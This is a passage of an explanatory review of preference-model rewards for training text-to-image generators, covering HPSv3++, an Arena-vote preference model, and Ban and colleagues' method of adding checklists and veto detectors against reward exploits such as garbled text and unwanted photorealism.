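| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 | 0.271 to 0.263 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.271 to 0.246 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.803 | – |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.831 | – |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.281 to 0.276 |
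| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.281 to 0.261 |

HPSv3++ prevented most of the late decline in GenEval scores for FLUX and some of it for SDXL. But CLIP scores fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3. The images may have lost content that GenEval doesn't test, or they may only have gained detail, which can also lower a CLIP score.

Twelve annotators compared the two trained versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. They didn't compare either version with the original Qwen-Image, so the study can't show whether training helped. The team acknowledges that both scores are easier to hack under aggressive training settings. With gentler settings, the difference between the two versions was harder to see.

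### Five million votes, and the same curve

Arena runs a website where people compare images from two unnamed generators, and it uses their votes to compute a leaderboard. On 5 June 2026, the leaderboard (Arena, 2026) listed 70 generators and 5.4 million votes, far more than any earlier dataset in this field.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on Arena's votes. The votes cover more than 100 generators, from April 2025 to June 2026, and about five million remained after the team filtered out careless voters and poor prompts. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over the data with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also made small random changes to the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images to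 make the score less sensitive to such differences.

They then trained one copy of FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on this score alone and another on PickScore alone. They used DiffusionNFT, which adds noise to finished images and trains the network to denoise towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones.

To measure quality, the team generated images for 1,000 held-out prompts from Arena's users. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each image with one from the original FLUX.2-dev on how well it matched the prompt, any lettering and overall quality. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second image. A win rate of 50% means the trained generator is no better than the original. The team tested versions saved after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 rounds of training.

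In both runs the training score kept rising while measured quality soon levelled off and then fell. The generator trained on Arena's score did better, but its best version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 53.3%. The generator trained on PickScore never won more than 46.1%. On matching the prompt, both were below 50% and getting worse. On looks, the generator trained on Arena's score stayed level with the original or ahead of it. Ban and colleagues conclude that a single overall score lets gains in looks, which are easier to achieve, make up for lost content.

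This is the closest published comparison of an old preference model with a very large new one, but the result reversed with a second judge. When GPT-5.4 judged the versions that Gemini had rated best, the PickScore version won 51.7% of comparisons and the Arena version 41.7%. Neither judge is reliable enough to establish which version is better. Hu and colleagues found that even Gemini 3 Pro agreed with experts only 75–80% of the time.

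Arena's preference model did worse on a stronger generator, Ideogram-4. Training on its score gave a win rate of 26.6% according to Gemini and 28.5% according to GPT-5.4, compared with 33.4% and 40.3% for PickScore. The model trained on five million recent votes therefore did more damage than the one from 2023. The damage occurred even though every Ideogram-4 run included a reward for correct lettering, which the team had added because training had harmed the generator's text.

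Combining older scores did not solve the problem either. The team tried a published recipe for FLUX.2-dev that uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP in every stage and adds object and text rewards in some. Its best version had a win rate of only 29.0% with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4.

### Checklists and the user's intent

Ban and colleagues kept the preference score but added rewards that check specific things. Hong and colleagues similarly trained on HPS plus object detection, but Ban's checks cover much more than objects.

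In a method from *Arena-T2I Hard*, a language model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each of 10,000 training prompts, about 18 per prompt on average. During training, a vision-language model answers the questions, and the reward is the share answered "yes". One example prompt asks for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Three of its 16 questions are whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, all three answers count as "no", so an otherwise perfect image gets 13 out of 16, or 0.81.

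The checklist also made the images worse when used alone. The generator washed out detail and dropped requested styles and scenery, and its win rate fell to 36.6%. Combining the checklist with the preference score worked better, but the generator then made requested things too obvious. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

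A second list therefore checks for things that shouldn't be there. This can go wrong too, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy with a few flowers. So a language model first labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the second list counts only for strict prompts:

- "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, because it leaves little room for additions.
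- "cat in red moccasins" is open, because almost any setting would suit it.

About 31% of the training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

### Vetoes that never pay a bonus

The team examined 205 cases where the best generator trained this way had failed and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had asked for, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also replaced requested art styles with cinematic photorealism. For example, a prompt requesting the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph.

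They wrote a detector for each exploit. The text detector checks a single image and runs on every prompt. The photorealism detector compares the image with one from the original generator to determine which looks more like a photograph, because it is hard to tell from one image whether the generator has drifted. This detector runs only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

A detector can cancel a positive preference reward but can't add anything. The team first puts each reward on a common scale by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. If z is the preference reward on that scale, the protected version is

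z_protected = z − v · max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The total reward is z_protected plus the checklist reward, plus the reward for avoiding additions if the prompt is strict. All have equal weight.

Here are three invented images for a prompt that isn't strict:

| Image | Preference z | After veto | Checklist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
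| Attractive, with garbled text | 1.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unattractive, with garbled text | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Without the veto, the second image would total 2.1 and training would reinforce its garbled text most strongly. The veto leaves the clean image with the highest total. That image gets no bonus for being clean, so the generator can't earn reward just by learning to pass the detector. But the veto is not a penalty, so the second image could still score above average in a group of low-scoring images.

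The final step subtracts the average for the prompt's group of 24 images and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Using the whole batch avoids magnifying tiny gaps in groups of nearly equal images, the problem that *Pref-GRPO* described.

### What each part contributed

The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev. The last row averages the LoRA weights of the versions trained with and without detectors.

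| Reward | Arena score, Gemini | Arena score, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| With checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| With check for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| With detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Averaged weights | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

The added rewards affected win rates more than the choice of preference model did, raising them by 10.6 to 16.5 points from the first row to the last. For the final version, switching from PickScore to Arena's model raised the win rate by 3.4 points with Gemini as the judge and lowered it by 5.1 points with GPT-5.4.

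More votes did seem to help when the checks were in place. The team repeated the training with earlier versions of Arena's preference model, without detectors. With Gemini as the judge, the win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. PickScore, trained on about half a million choices, gave 58.1%, so at a similar amount of data, a much larger network and newer images added about three points.

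How the team combined the rewards also mattered. Checking every prompt for additions, instead of only strict ones, lowered the Gemini win rate from 64.2% to 60.5% with Arena's score and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore. Using the detectors as an ordinary reward, so that the generator earned points for clean images, lowered it further, from 63.5% to 52.6% with Arena's score and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

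The evidence that the detectors helped is weaker, since adding them left the win rate about the same. They may have helped through the averaging, because the two versions failed on different prompts. Averaging two versions of the same run with detectors gave 64.4% with Arena's score, compared with 66.0% for the mixed pair. Averaging also shrinks any change the two versions don't share, much like the LoRA scaling that Clark and colleagues used to undo over-optimisation.

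These figures are probably a little high, because the team chose the best of five saved versions using the same prompts and Gemini judge. On 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the final version still won 60.1%. The check for additions barely helped on these prompts, raising the win rate from 55.6% to 56.3%, perhaps because they are simpler. The team ran each experiment with only one random seed. The win rates are also based on one image per prompt, so they can't show a loss of variety.

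### Results on Arena's own leaderboard

Ban and colleagues then entered the trained generators in Arena's public comparisons, where users voted without knowing which generator had made which image.

| Generator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

A gain of 69 Elo points means the trained FLUX.2-dev should beat the original about 60% of the time. If the two ratings' margins of error are independent, the gain has a margin of about 19 points, so the improvement is clear. Ideogram-4 gained just under 20 points, with a margin of about 14, which means the trained version should beat the original 53% of the time. This put it ahead of every other open generator on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026.

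The starting score of 1133 for FLUX.2-dev may be low. Arena's June leaderboard lists what is probably the same generator, a Black Forest Labs model with a non-commercial licence, at 1150 ± 5. Starting from that score, the gain would be 52 points. Comparing with 1133 is still the fairer test of the training, because the team ran both versions with the same settings.

Blind votes from real users are much stronger evidence than another automatic score. They show that training with a preference score can produce images people like better when other rewards protect the content. But we can't tell which parts of the training method were necessary, because the leaderboard results include no generator trained on a preference score alone.

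Arena supplied the votes, trained the preference model and runs the leaderboard, and the training prompts came from its users. The votes are real, but the generators were trained on the preferences of the same community that then judged them, so people elsewhere might see a smaller improvement. The PickScore version is a partial check, because PickScore was trained on a different community's preferences and that version also beat the original according to both AI judges. The team reports no leaderboard result for it.
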